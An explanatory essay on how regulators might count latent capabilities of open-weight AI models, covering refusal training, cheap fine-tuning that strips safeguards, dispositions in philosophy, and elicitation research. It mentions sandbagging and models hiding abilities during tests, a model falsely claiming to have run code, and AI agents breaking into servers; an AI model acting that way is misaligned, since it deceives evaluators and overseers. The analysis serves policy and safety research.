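# Which latent capabilities of open-weight AI models should count as present for regulation

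## What is a latent capability, and why do open weights make it a question for regulators?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. These parameters, or weights, are numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine what the model produces from a given input. Governments and AI developers have begun to set capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability in areas such as cyberattack or biology. Once a model reaches a threshold, a rule or company policy may require extra safeguards or forbid release.

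Applying a threshold requires measuring the model, which is harder with open weights because people who download the model can keep changing it. A test on release day covers only the first of many versions. A latent capability is an ability the model does not show as released but would show after some further step. That step might be an afternoon's work or a training run costing millions, and people disagree about how large it can be for the capability to count as present.

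### How a model comes by its abilities

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a model into stages, of which pre-training is the most resource-intensive. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through a network of simple connected units. The weights record the strength of the connections between units, and an algorithm adjusts them when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been shaped into an assistant.

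After pre-training, the developer moves on to post-training. Much of this is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a comparatively small set of data, such as radiological images if the model is to help in a hospital. Reinforcement learning, another post-training method, rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers also use refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests without necessarily removing the knowledge it would need to answer them. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, models pick up most of their core knowledge in pre-training, and developers find it hard to remove afterwards.

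Fine-tuning can cost very little compared with pre-training. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, on the outputs of a stronger one. Many people who could never have trained the base model could afford that, and open weights give them the base model to start from.

A model's performance can also change without any change to its weights. Users can get better answers by improving the prompt, which is the input they give the model. Scaffolding is software around the model that lets it plan, use tools such as a calculator, or act on the web. Users can also allow the model more computation per question, so that it works through intermediate steps before answering. Since the start of 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. Elicitation is any effort to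 bring out the most a model can do, by prompting, tools, more computation or fine-tuning.

What a model can do depends on the conditions in which it is used. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues defines capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The developer has a lot of control over those conditions while the model stays on its servers, but people who run the model on their own computers set the conditions themselves.

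### Three reasons for a low score

A model may do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge for at least three reasons, and these have different implications for anyone deciding whether to allow its release.

A model may have an ability but withhold it. This is a suppressed capability, and the usual cause is refusal training. The model declines to answer, and the tester marks the answer wrong. A more unusual cause is sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on an evaluation, potentially to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions. In both cases the model still has the knowledge, and the low score reflects how it behaved during the test.

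Or the model may have the ability without anyone having drawn it out. The prompts were clumsy, say, or the tester gave it no tools, or it is a base model that continues text competently but has had no training in answering questions. The result is under-elicitation: a score below what the model could have reached with better elicitation. The gap can be wide. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a way of training pre-trained models on a range of tasks with no human supervision, and the results matched or exceeded those of training with human supervision. Nobody supplied the right answers, so the ability must largely have been in the weights beforehand. (The tasks were not hazardous ones, and the result doesn't show that every ability can be had this way.)

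The remaining explanation is that the model lacks the ability. Someone might still teach it by training the model on material that was missing from its original training data or that it didn't learn the first time. A capability that the model could gain only from information supplied after release is a learnable capability. For example, a model can't have hidden knowledge of a body of specialist results that was never in its training data.

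The three are easy to tell apart in theory but hard to tell apart in practice, because a single round of fine-tuning can weaken refusals, draw out a dormant skill and add new facts, while the tester sees only one score rise. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), a theoretical paper that offers a way to measure the difference, treats the distinction between surfacing latent capabilities and teaching new ones as essential to evaluating models.

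There may not be a sharp line between knowing a fact and not knowing it, either. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a language model on entries from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a medical vocabulary that pairs each clinical term with an identifier code. The model learned a pairing more accurately if it had shown some latent knowledge of it beforehand. The researchers suggest, though they call the idea somewhat speculative, that where a weak association already exists, fine-tuning only has to shift probability towards the right code and away from many implausible ones. If so, a model can partly know a fact. And a term that one model partly knows may be unknown to another, so facts have to be sorted into latent and learnable separately for each model.

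### What changes when the weights go out

Closed models have latent capabilities too, and customers can use a developer's paid fine-tuning service to undo its safeguards. But the developer of a closed model can still respond, and it loses most of that ability once it releases the weights.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall downloaded copies or make anyone install a corrected version. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, the main library for sharing models, can take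 a model down, and Bengio and colleagues count this as a significant barrier to casual misuse. But removal does little to stop a determined person who already has a copy or finds one elsewhere.

Developers commonly run a closed model with separate programs that filter its inputs and outputs. A developer can publish these filters alongside open weights, and many honest users will want them, but anyone who downloads the model can choose not to run them. A safety assessment that relies on the filters therefore applies only to the developer's own service, not to downloaded copies.

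The developer also loses the ability to monitor how people use the model. With a closed model, it can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts, but a downloaded model may not run on a server at all. The Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* describes one such model, Meta's Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a personal computer with a single graphics card.

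Anyone who downloads the model can also modify it. Here, "tampering" means any change to a model's weights or internal activity after release, whatever the motive. Casper and colleagues use the word for hostile changes, and Bengio and colleagues use it for secret interference while a system is being developed. Many of these changes are the reason people want open weights. Users adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes. A low tendency to refuse can also be useful. When OpenAI agents broke into its servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with advanced closed models, but their safeguards blocked the attempts, so it used open-weight models instead (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*).

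This last change matters most for latent capability. Casper and colleagues hold that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the most a practical defence can do is make harmful fine-tuning take a lot of effort. Taken strictly, this means a regulator has to ask how much effort a downloader would need to bring out a forbidden ability, because with unlimited effort a downloader could nearly always do it.

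### Why regulators are asking now

Under President Biden, NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, studied what policy should apply to powerful models whose weights are widely available. The question became urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the release prompted an industry campaign to defend open weights. Axios also reports that the Trump administration has weighed action against open-source models, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of stealing American research through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

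Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, argues against prohibition and premature restrictions. It also acknowledges that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, did not sign the letter, but he also opposes a ban and writes that nobody can withdraw weights once they are released. He wants mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release, with the results determining whether open models carry more risk. The signatories expect openness to help defenders, but Amodei thinks it at least as likely that attackers would gain more in some fields, especially biology.

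Regulators who require testing still have to decide whether latent capabilities count, because a tester can examine the model as the developer releases it or first remove its refusals and fine-tune it. The two procedures may give very different scores for the same released model, and a law that only requires testing doesn't specify which to use. This choice may not come up soon in the United States. Two people whom Reuters interviewed for the story in The Standard said the administration told developers in August that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests.

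After China's government proposed an export ban on AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure and government networks, several leading developers released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Tencent cut back cyber functions in its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Alibaba published its newest Qwen flagship without the weights. A model may show weaker abilities because the developer trained it to decline or because it never learned the material. The two cases could look identical on an ordinary test, but a downloader could undo the training to decline far more easily than teach the model the missing material.

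### Model M

The sections that follow use an invented example to illustrate the issue. The model is fictional, and the figures are made up to be easy to compare.

The developer of Model M, an open-weight model, gives it a test of hazardous knowledge marked out of 100, with no points for refusals. The rule in force sets a capability threshold of 60, and a model that scores 60 or more may not be released with open weights. Testers try M in four conditions. The cost column is a rough measure of M's unlocking cost because it counts only money, while the full unlocking cost would also include the data, computing, skill and time needed.

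| What the testers do to M (invented) | Approximate cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: M as released | none | 12 |
| Remove its refusals | $10 | 41 |
| Fine-tune it on 1,000 examples | $1,000 | 58 |
| Train it on a large specialist corpus | $1 million | 70 |

Which of these is M's capability?

The developer will point to 12, the score of the only version it made. Someone worried about misuse will answer that a $10 change uncovers 29 points that were in the weights all along. Both can accept every number in the table. The 58 is harder to classify, because a thousand examples might only have shown M what sort of answer the test rewards, or might have contained part of the answers. It is also just two points below the threshold. Many people would want a safety margin, so that a model scoring slightly below the threshold still counts as having crossed it, to allow for error in the test and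 later improvements in technique. A five-point margin would be enough to make M fail at 58 instead of passing.

M scores 70 after training on a specialist corpus, which brings in a great deal that M never had. Regulators who counted such training against M would have to explain why they don't count it against every other model that could be given the same training. But a million dollars is a small sum for a government or a large company, and with open weights only one party needs to spend it. If that party publishes the result, anyone can download a model that scores 70. People do share altered models freely. CBS News counted more than 8,000 on Hugging Face under the common name for models stripped of their refusals.

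None of the four scores measures M's marginal risk, which is the risk its release would add to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. If a rival model scoring 75 is already on the internet, M may add little risk at any of the four scores. A regulator who knew M's marginal risk exactly might still not know whether to score M, the file the developer proposes to publish, at 12, 41, 58 or 70.

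## When does a dormant capacity count as a real potential?

Scoring Model M above 12 means crediting it with something it could do but doesn't yet. Philosophers call this potentiality, and they have long had trouble limiting it. If a thing is potentially whatever someone could eventually turn it into, then nearly everything is potentially nearly everything else, so a useful account has to exclude some ways of changing the thing.

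### Earth, bricks and grammar

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle says that earth is not potentially a man, because it would first have to become seed. Even seed may not yet be potentially a man, because it must enter something else and change before it can develop by itself. He likewise denies that earth is potentially a statue, since it must first become brass.

Aristotle's test depends on where the change comes from. A growing thing is potentially whatever it will become by itself if nothing external hinders it. A house needs a builder, so he looks at the materials, which are potentially a house if nothing in them prevents it and there is "nothing which must be added or taken away or changed". He also notes that people call a casket wooden, not earthen, even though they call wood earthen. For him, only the nearest material, the wood, is potentially the casket.

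A downloaded model doesn't develop by itself, so the house is the better comparison. Taken strictly, Aristotle's test leaves M at 12, because its refusals hinder the result and somebody has to remove them. But a builder also cuts and moves timber, and Aristotle can't mean that this disqualifies the timber. To apply the test, we must already be able to distinguish preparing the materials from building the house, and removing M's refusals could count as either.

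Aristotle's discussion of knowledge in *On the Soul* is more helpful here. He distinguishes three ways of calling someone a knower. Any human being is a knower in the sense of belonging to a kind that can learn. Someone who has learned grammar is a knower because he can use it at will, if nothing external prevents him. Someone who is using his grammar now, for instance to recognise a letter A, is a knower in the full sense. The first two are both potential knowers, but the first has to be changed by teaching, while the second only has to use what he has already learned. Aristotle thinks it would be absurd to say that a builder is altered when he uses his skill to build. He compares the two kinds of potential to a boy's and a grown man's potential to be a general.

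On this division, a suppressed capability resembles the knowledge of a silent grammarian, and a learnable one resembles a pupil's ability to learn grammar. This gives some support to scoring M at 41, but the analogy is imperfect. M's refusals are in its weights, whereas something external stops the grammarian. Fine-tuning also changes the weights whether it removes a refusal or teaches a fact, so a change in the weights can't distinguish the two cases. And de Haas stresses that Aristotle's stages of knowledge are distinct, not degrees of one thing, which leaves no obvious place for the half-known medical codes in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*.

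### Masks, finks and degrees

Modern philosophers have mostly approached the problem through dispositions such as fragility and solubility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the simplest account, the simple conditional analysis, under which an object is disposed to respond to a trigger in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way if the trigger occurred. On this account, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck.

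Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird describe well-known counterexamples, now called masks. A glass wrapped in packing material wouldn't break if struck, but most people would still call it fragile. *Teleological Dispositions* retells Bird's case of a poison that doesn't kill because the victim takes an antidote.

C. B. Martin's counterexample is an imagined device called a fink, which is attached to a dead electrical wire. The fink senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live just before contact. Current would flow if anyone touched the wire, yet the wire is dead until then. The device can also run in reverse, making a live wire dead whenever something is about to touch it.

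An object can also mimic a disposition it lacks. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would break if struck near a man who hates styrofoam, because he would hear the distinctive sound and tear the dish apart.

Each of these cases has a counterpart in model testing. A filter on a model's outputs is like the packing material. Fine-tuning a model to find out whether it has an ability may work like Martin's device, because the training can create the ability during the test. A tester who leaves the answer in the prompt is like the man who hates styrofoam, because the right result comes from a person rather than the thing being tested.

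In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis repairs the conditional analysis by requiring that the object have an intrinsic property that lasts long enough to join with the trigger in causing the response. The dead wire doesn't count as live because it had no such property before the device acted. For a fine-tuned model, the equivalent question is whether its success depends on something that was in the weights before training and remained there. Lewis also notes that when two things act on each other, one can ascribe the disposition to either of them or to the pair. The choice doesn't matter in ordinary cases, but it can in a finkish case, because their meeting may change one or both. A model and a training set are such a pair, since training changes the model.

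The repair works less well for masks, because the packed glass keeps its structure throughout and still doesn't break. In *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, Schlosser agrees that the repair handles finks but fails on masks, and proposes a further revision.

Refusal training is harder to classify than a filter because it changes the model itself. Philosophers disagree about whether an object can have a disposition if something internal to the object would always stop the disposition from showing. Sungho Choi says it can't. On his view, a glass isn't fragile if its own make-up would cause it to lose its brittle structure whenever someone struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Randolph Clarke, Michael Fara and several others among his critics. A model whose trained refusals never failed would lack the refused ability if Choi is right, but could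 still have it if his critics are.

Barbara Vetter's *Potentiality* (2015) defines dispositions without a trigger and builds from them a broader account of what individual things have the potential to do. Vetter proposes that a thing is fragile if and only if it "could break easily". Because ease comes in degrees, potentials do too. On her account, a thing is disposed to break if it breaks in a large enough proportion of the relevant cases, and what counts as large enough depends on the context. Her account, like others that appeal to proportions, faces the difficulty that there are infinitely many cases and no agreed way to weight them.

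Vetter (2021), in *Essence, Potentiality, and Modality*, adds that potentials can be gained and lost. Ice loses its potential to break when it melts and regains it when it freezes. Two objects can also jointly have a potential that neither has on its own. And a potential can be iterated, meaning that it is a potential to have further potentials. For example, someone who can't swim may be able to learn. M's score of 70 reflects an iterated potential, because M can become a model that can score 70. Vetter needs a very broad notion of potential because she uses iterated potentials to explain what is possible at all, but a regulator needs a narrower one.

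### What it means for a model to "try"

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply the conditional analysis to language models. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task were it to "try".

One simple view, which most practitioners probably hold, is that a model can do a task if it reliably does it under some conditions. These conditions include the prompt, the sampling method and any software around the model. On this view, a model that fails with a clumsy prompt still has the capability if it reliably succeeds with a good one. But if a user tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding the numbers.

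Trying is meant to exclude such cases. Harding and Sharadin don't suppose that a model has a will or intentions. In their sense a model tries to add when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding. They offer a behavioural test with two parts:

- Change something that matters to the task, such as 23 to 24, and the output should change.
- Change something that doesn't matter, such as "what is 23 + 34" to "what is the sum of 23 and 34", and the output should stay the same.

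A model that prints 57 because it was told to isn't attempting the addition, since it would also print 57 for 24 + 34. A wrong answer can still be an attempt. The tester discards outputs that weren't attempts, calculates the success rate on the rest, and repeats this under several sets of conditions. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds when it tries under at least one set of conditions.

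This explains refusals well. Developers often train a model on human preferences between its outputs, which makes it much less likely to attempt harmful tasks. Harding and Sharadin argue that for most capabilities, this training doesn't change how often the model succeeds when it tries. The training involves few updates compared with earlier training, the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model, and both prompts and further fine-tuning can bypass its effects.

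Suppose Model M's test has 100 questions worth one mark each, and that M as released refuses 75 and gets 12 of the other 25 right. Its success rate is 48% on the questions it attempts and 12% overall. The 48% figure overestimates what M would score without refusals. Once the testers remove them, M scores 41%, so it got only 29 of the 75 refused questions right, or about 39%. The questions it had answered before were the easier ones. Harding and Sharadin warn that evidence gets weaker as attempts get rarer, and a model trained to refuse hazardous questions may attempt hardly any. They suggest that testers may then have to examine the model's internal states.

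A model that refused perfectly, so that no prompt could get it to attempt the task, is a harder case for them. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet they think we would want to say that the training had removed the ability. They offer an amendment, borrowed from work on human abilities, which requires that some suitable action be practically available. An action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that would carry it out. Under this amendment, the model that refused perfectly would lack the ability.

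That answer is reasonable for a closed model whose users can only send prompts. With open weights, somebody can fine-tune the refusals away. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and parameters, so they regard the fine-tuned version as a different model with its own abilities. In a footnote, though, they accept that if fine-tuning takes very little computing compared with the original training, its success is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. This conflicts with the amendment when an open-weight model refuses every prompt but loses its refusals after $10 of fine-tuning, because the amendment excludes the ability despite that evidence.

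An engineer may not need the concept of latent capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a model's stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, which is sensible for deciding what training data to add next. By that definition, M as released has whatever capability its 12 marks show, and the question of latent capability doesn't arise until someone changes the conditions.

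### The triviality problem

Fine-tuning differs from training from scratch only in degree. Harding and Sharadin say that tuning an existing model is no different in kind from training a new one that starts from the old weights. So anyone can keep training M until almost nothing of the original remains. More crudely, they can overwrite every weight with those of a stronger model of the same architecture.

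If a model potentially has every ability it would have after some change to its weights, then it potentially has every ability that any network with its architecture could have, because its weights can be completely overwritten. The same is true of a file of random numbers in the same format. All models with the same architecture would therefore have the same potential, whatever they had learned, and a capability threshold based on this definition would forbid all of them or none.

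Aristotle's pupil has a very general potential. According to Bowin, in *Aristotle on ‘First Transitions’ in De Anima II 5*, the pupil can go from being able to know to knowing because his "kind and matter" are suitable. A network's architecture corresponds to the pupil's kind. A regulator can infer from it that the network could learn a great deal, but not what this particular network has learned.

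Changes to the prompt raise the same difficulty. The test for trying would catch a user who puts a complete answer in the prompt and asks the model to copy it. A long manual is harder to rule out. If the model applies the manual correctly to new questions, its answers change when they should and stay the same when they should, so it passes even though the hazardous knowledge came from the manual.

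### Four ways to restrict it

There are four obvious criteria for deciding which changes to allow. The table gives the result of each for an ability that M doesn't show because M refuses, because nobody has found the right prompt, or because M lacks the knowledge.

| Criterion | Refusal | Missing prompt | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small effort | Counts if refusals are cheap to remove | Counts if the prompt is easy to find | Counts if the facts are cheap to supply |
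| Information already inside | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Same model survives the change | Counts only if a prompt can get round it | Counts | Counts only if a document or search tool supplies it |
| Likely in normal conditions | Depends on whose conditions | Depends on the users' skill | Usually doesn't count |

**Small effort** is the criterion closest to Vetter's idea of what could happen easily. It deals well with M's refusals, but it needs a cut-off, and nothing about M determines where to put it between $10 and $1 million. Measuring effort against the cost of the original training, as Harding and Sharadin suggest for computing, would oddly credit more expensive models with more of what other people later teach them. If M cost $100 million to train, the $1 million specialist corpus would be only 1% of that and might well count as small.

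The effort needed to unlock a capability also depends on the rest of the world. If someone publishes a better method, or a copy of M with its refusals already removed, the effort falls even though M's own file is unchanged. A philosopher who thinks that dispositions depend only on an object's intrinsic properties will object to this, but a regulator may not, because the danger really has increased. A bigger problem for a regulator might be that a small-effort test counts an ability as present even when M lacks the necessary knowledge, as long as that knowledge is easy to add. Adding ten pages of specialist results could take almost no effort, and M would then be counted as having an ability whose hazardous content was all in those pages.

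Requiring that the **information already be inside** the model avoids that problem, and it matches Lewis's demand for a property that was there beforehand. But a model can have information without being able to use it. The rules of chess determine the best opening move, so anyone who knows the rules has, in one sense, all the information needed to find it, yet nobody can work it out. A model could likewise contain every fact needed for a task, even though no affordable elicitation could get it to combine them.

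The criterion can also be too lenient. M might contain every step of a dangerous procedure except one, which might be in a public textbook. Under the criterion, M lacks the ability, although a user could add the missing step in minutes. Researchers have proposed ways to measure how much information fine-tuning adds, but even a very small amount can be enough to complete a dangerous ability.

Requiring that **the same model survive the change** has odd consequences, though it seems to follow from Vetter's view that no object can manifest another object's potentials. If fine-tuning creates a new model, the new model's score of 41 can't manifest anything in the old one. A prompt that gets round M's refusals would then show something about M, but a $10 fine-tune that produces the same answers wouldn't. Even rounding the weights to fit the model on a smaller computer would produce a different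 model with its own abilities.

A looser standard would treat M like a person, who remains the same person after learning grammar. M would then remain the same model after training on the specialist corpus, but it could also remain the same after almost any amount of further training, which brings back the triviality problem. Harding and Sharadin say that where a model begins and ends is largely a matter of convention, to be settled by what is useful for evaluation. A regulator could adopt another convention, but would need to justify it on grounds other than the model's identity.

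*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a precise version of **likelihood**, the probability that a model with its current parameters solves a given task within a computing budget. Success is practically impossible if this probability is below a tiny bound. The task is within the model's capability if the probability exceeds a higher bound, which is set to exclude lucky guesses.

Dangerous tasks can fall between the bounds. If a model succeeds once in a hundred independent attempts, 500 attempts give a better than 99% chance of at least one success. A user who wants a working program can find it by running the program from each attempt, though the success is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt succeeded. Harding and Sharadin accept that the required reliability depends on the capability, and that for some harmful capabilities, success in a single situation may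 be a concern.

The phrase "normal conditions" has a further problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry that such a clause is empty, so that "it would break if struck under standard conditions" means only that it would break unless it didn't. With open weights, the phrase is also ambiguous. Refusals may hold in nearly every conversation on the developer's own service, but the thousands of altered versions that CBS News counted suggest that removing refusals is fairly common among people who download models. Test conditions aren't a safe substitute, since some models may hide abilities when tested. And if the rule is meant to guard against a few determined attackers, what most users do is irrelevant.

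### Whether a regulator needs the metaphysics

Choi and Lars Gundersen say that the packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. Other philosophers say that it is disposed to break when struck, and that the packing masks the disposition. Both groups expect the same things to happen to the glass, so a carrier who knows what will happen can handle the parcel without deciding which group is right.

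A regulator can do much the same with M. M's score after each kind of change doesn't depend on which theory of potential is right. A rule can specify the relevant conditions (who is acting, with what money, skill and data, and starting from which file) and apply its threshold to the score under those conditions, without establishing which score is M's real capability. That seems to be enough for most regulatory purposes, and it avoids relying on any of the four criteria, none of which gives an acceptable answer in every case.

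The answer still depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule is meant to prevent harm, what matters most is how hard the ability is to unlock, and it matters little whether an easy route to a dangerous ability uncovers old knowledge or adds new knowledge. The source of the knowledge matters a great deal, however, if the rule is meant to decide what the developer should answer for. M's developer put the knowledge behind the 41 into the weights, but whoever supplied the specialist corpus is responsible for much of the rise to 70.

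So the same ability might reasonably count under one rule and not under another. If a rule is meant to prevent harm and includes a safety margin, M's 58 could be enough to stop its release, because very many people can afford $1,000. Whether the developer should be held responsible for the 58 depends on what was in the thousand examples.

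## Does fine-tuning reveal a capability or teach it?

The thousand training examples that took Model M from 41 to 58 may have drawn out a capability it already had or taught it a new one. Reading the examples wouldn't show which, because M may have already learned the facts in them during pre-training. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence in the training process, such as how many weights have to change and how much information the model has to take in.

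### A thin layer over old abilities

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues made an early experimental case that fine-tuning mostly reveals capabilities. They worked mainly with small artificial models, because nobody can list in advance everything a real language model can do. In some experiments they used Tracr, software that turns a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They therefore knew exactly what each of these models could do before they fine-tuned it. In other experiments they trained a small model from scratch on strings generated by an artificial grammar.

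Under their definition, a model has a capability if a simple linear readout from one of its layers gives the right answer for every input in a stated domain. The definition doesn't depend on the model's final output, so a model that works out the answer internally and then outputs something else still has the capability. The domain is part of the definition because a circuit that adds 8-bit numbers can add, but only up to 8 bits.

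In the main experiment, the researchers took a model that could already count one letter in a string and fine-tuned it to count another. In some of the new training data, the two counts always differed by the same amount. If there are always three more *b*'s than *a*'s, for example, a model that finds five *a*'s can answer "eight" without counting the *b*'s. It will be right whenever the pattern holds and wrong on most other strings.

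Jain and colleagues call this sort of addition a wrapper, a small transformation on top of an existing ability. They found that fine-tuning rarely changed the ability itself. The wrapper often sat in so few weights or neurons that removing them returned the model to its original task. When a fine-tuned model seemed to have lost an ability, a few steps of further training on some of the original data restored it. They found supporting results in language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. They also warn that people may accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper by fine-tuning it for something unrelated.

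If refusal training is a wrapper, the capability behind M's score of 41 was in the weights before anyone altered the refusals. The experiments give less support for crediting M with the 58, because a wrapper can only reuse existing capabilities and the researchers chose tasks close to ones the model could already do. They also only studied fine-tuning with a smaller dataset than in pre-training and a learning rate (which controls how far each step moves the weights) usually ten to a thousand times lower. M's 70 came from training on a large specialist corpus, and training on that scale may well build new capabilities.

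### How few weights have to change

Researchers can't write a known program into a large language model, but they can restrict how much of it changes during training. That is the approach of *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Its authors picked a small number of weights at random, trained only those, and compared the result with full fine-tuning. They express it as a share of the performance gap:

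share recovered = (score with few weights trained − score before) ÷ (score after full fine-tuning − score before)

If full fine-tuning raises M from 41 to 58 marks, the gap is 17 marks, and restricted fine-tuning that reaches 49.5 recovers half of it.

Training as few as 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fits the relation between the number of trained weights and the share of the gap recovered. The paper reports the same pattern across task formats, subject areas, model families and sizes, including reasoning models, and when models used more computation per question. These figures are upper bounds on how many weights a task needs, because carefully chosen weights might do as well as a larger number chosen at random.

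This points towards revealing, because 100 weights can hold very little information. A weight stored in a common format takes up 32 bits, so 100 of them can hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text. Nearly all the information behind the recovered half of the gap must therefore have been in the billions of weights that stayed fixed. The same reasoning is weaker for the 95% figure, because 10,000 weights could hold up to 40,000 bytes, enough for a textbook chapter, although in practice weights store far less than their maximum.

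Part of the gap may arise because the starting model has had only pre-training and doesn't answer in the expected form. Changing very few weights might fix the form and gain many marks. Fine-tuning would still be revealing a capability in that case, but the gain would be little evidence about the harder questions in the remaining half.

The same training data can affect different models differently. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, an open-weight model, on worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. With as few as 29 solutions, the 32-billion-parameter model recovered substantial reasoning performance. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models gained little or got worse, even though their predictions on held-out data improved. The researchers take this as evidence that the training activates an ability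 that only the large model has. That seems the most likely explanation, though small models could also just be worse at learning from 29 examples. Either way, a regulator couldn't label a training set "revealing" based on its size and apply that label to every model.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a test for hidden tendencies, meaning things a model can do but does only in unusual contexts. They trained part of an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model, on blatant examples of the behaviour they were testing for. One model they tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't. Training 5% of the adapter on examples of this had 64% of the effect of training all of it. The figure was zero for two comparison behaviours, lashing out in anger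 and recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had not found in the model.

The comparison works only when the number of weights trained is within a certain range. When the researchers trained too few, the models learned nothing, and when they trained too many, the models learned the new behaviours about as well as the hidden ones. Unrestricted fine-tuning is therefore a poor way to tell which behaviours were there before. The method also struggled with one of the five planted habits, which was to do only part of a list of tasks. Since Kane and colleagues studied behaviours the models were known to be capable of, it remains to be shown that the same test can tell a hidden ability from a missing one.

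### How much information the model takes in

The number of trained weights is a crude measure, because a weight can carry a lot of information or almost none. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* instead proposes measuring how many bits of useful information the model takes from the training data. The calculation has four steps and relies on a standard result of information theory: the better someone can predict a message, the fewer bits they need to send it.

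1. Before the model trains on an example, note the probability *p* that it gives to the right answer. The cost of that answer is −log₂ *p* bits. On a question with four options, a blind guess has a probability of one in four and costs 2 bits. An answer the model is sure of costs nothing.
2. Train on the example, go on to the next, and add up the costs. The total is what it would take to send all the answers to somebody who has the same starting model and the same questions, and who trains a copy in the same way as the answers arrive.
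3. When training is over, measure the average cost per answer on new questions of the same kind. Multiply it by the number of training examples.
4. Subtract the result of step 3 from the total in step 2.

With *n* examples, this gives

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × L(test)

where ℓ₁ is the cost of the first answer just before the model trains on it, and so on, and L(test) is the finished model's average cost on new questions. EDL stands for excess description length.

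Suppose we fine-tune a model on 1,000 questions with four options each. Encoding the answers during training takes 1,400 bits in total, and encoding answers to new questions with the finished model takes 0.9 bits per answer. Then *n* × L(test) is 900 bits, and the excess description length is 1,400 − 900 = 500 bits, or half a bit per example.

The 900 bits must be measured on new questions. A tester who reused the 1,000 training questions might find that the answers now take only 100 bits, because the model had memorised them, and would wrongly calculate a difference of 1,300 bits. Random answers make a useful check. If someone assigns the correct options at random, the model can memorise them but can't get any better at new questions, so both terms come to about 2,000 bits and the difference is about zero.

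A value of 500 bits doesn't by itself show whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it, so the paper looks at how the value changes as the training set grows and how large it is for a given improvement. When fine-tuning reveals an ability, the first few examples produce most of the improvement, so the bits per example fall steadily as the training set grows. When it teaches one, the bits per example may rise before they fall. In the invented figures below, both models start out guessing and predict new answers about equally well by 10,000 examples.

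| Training examples | Model A: total bits | Model A: bits per example | Model B: total bits | Model B: bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 0.35 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 0.06 | 500 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 3,000 | 0.30 |

Model A shows the pattern expected when fine-tuning reveals a capability, while Model B shows the pattern expected when fine-tuning teaches one. B performs no better than A after fine-tuning, but it has absorbed thirty times as much information.

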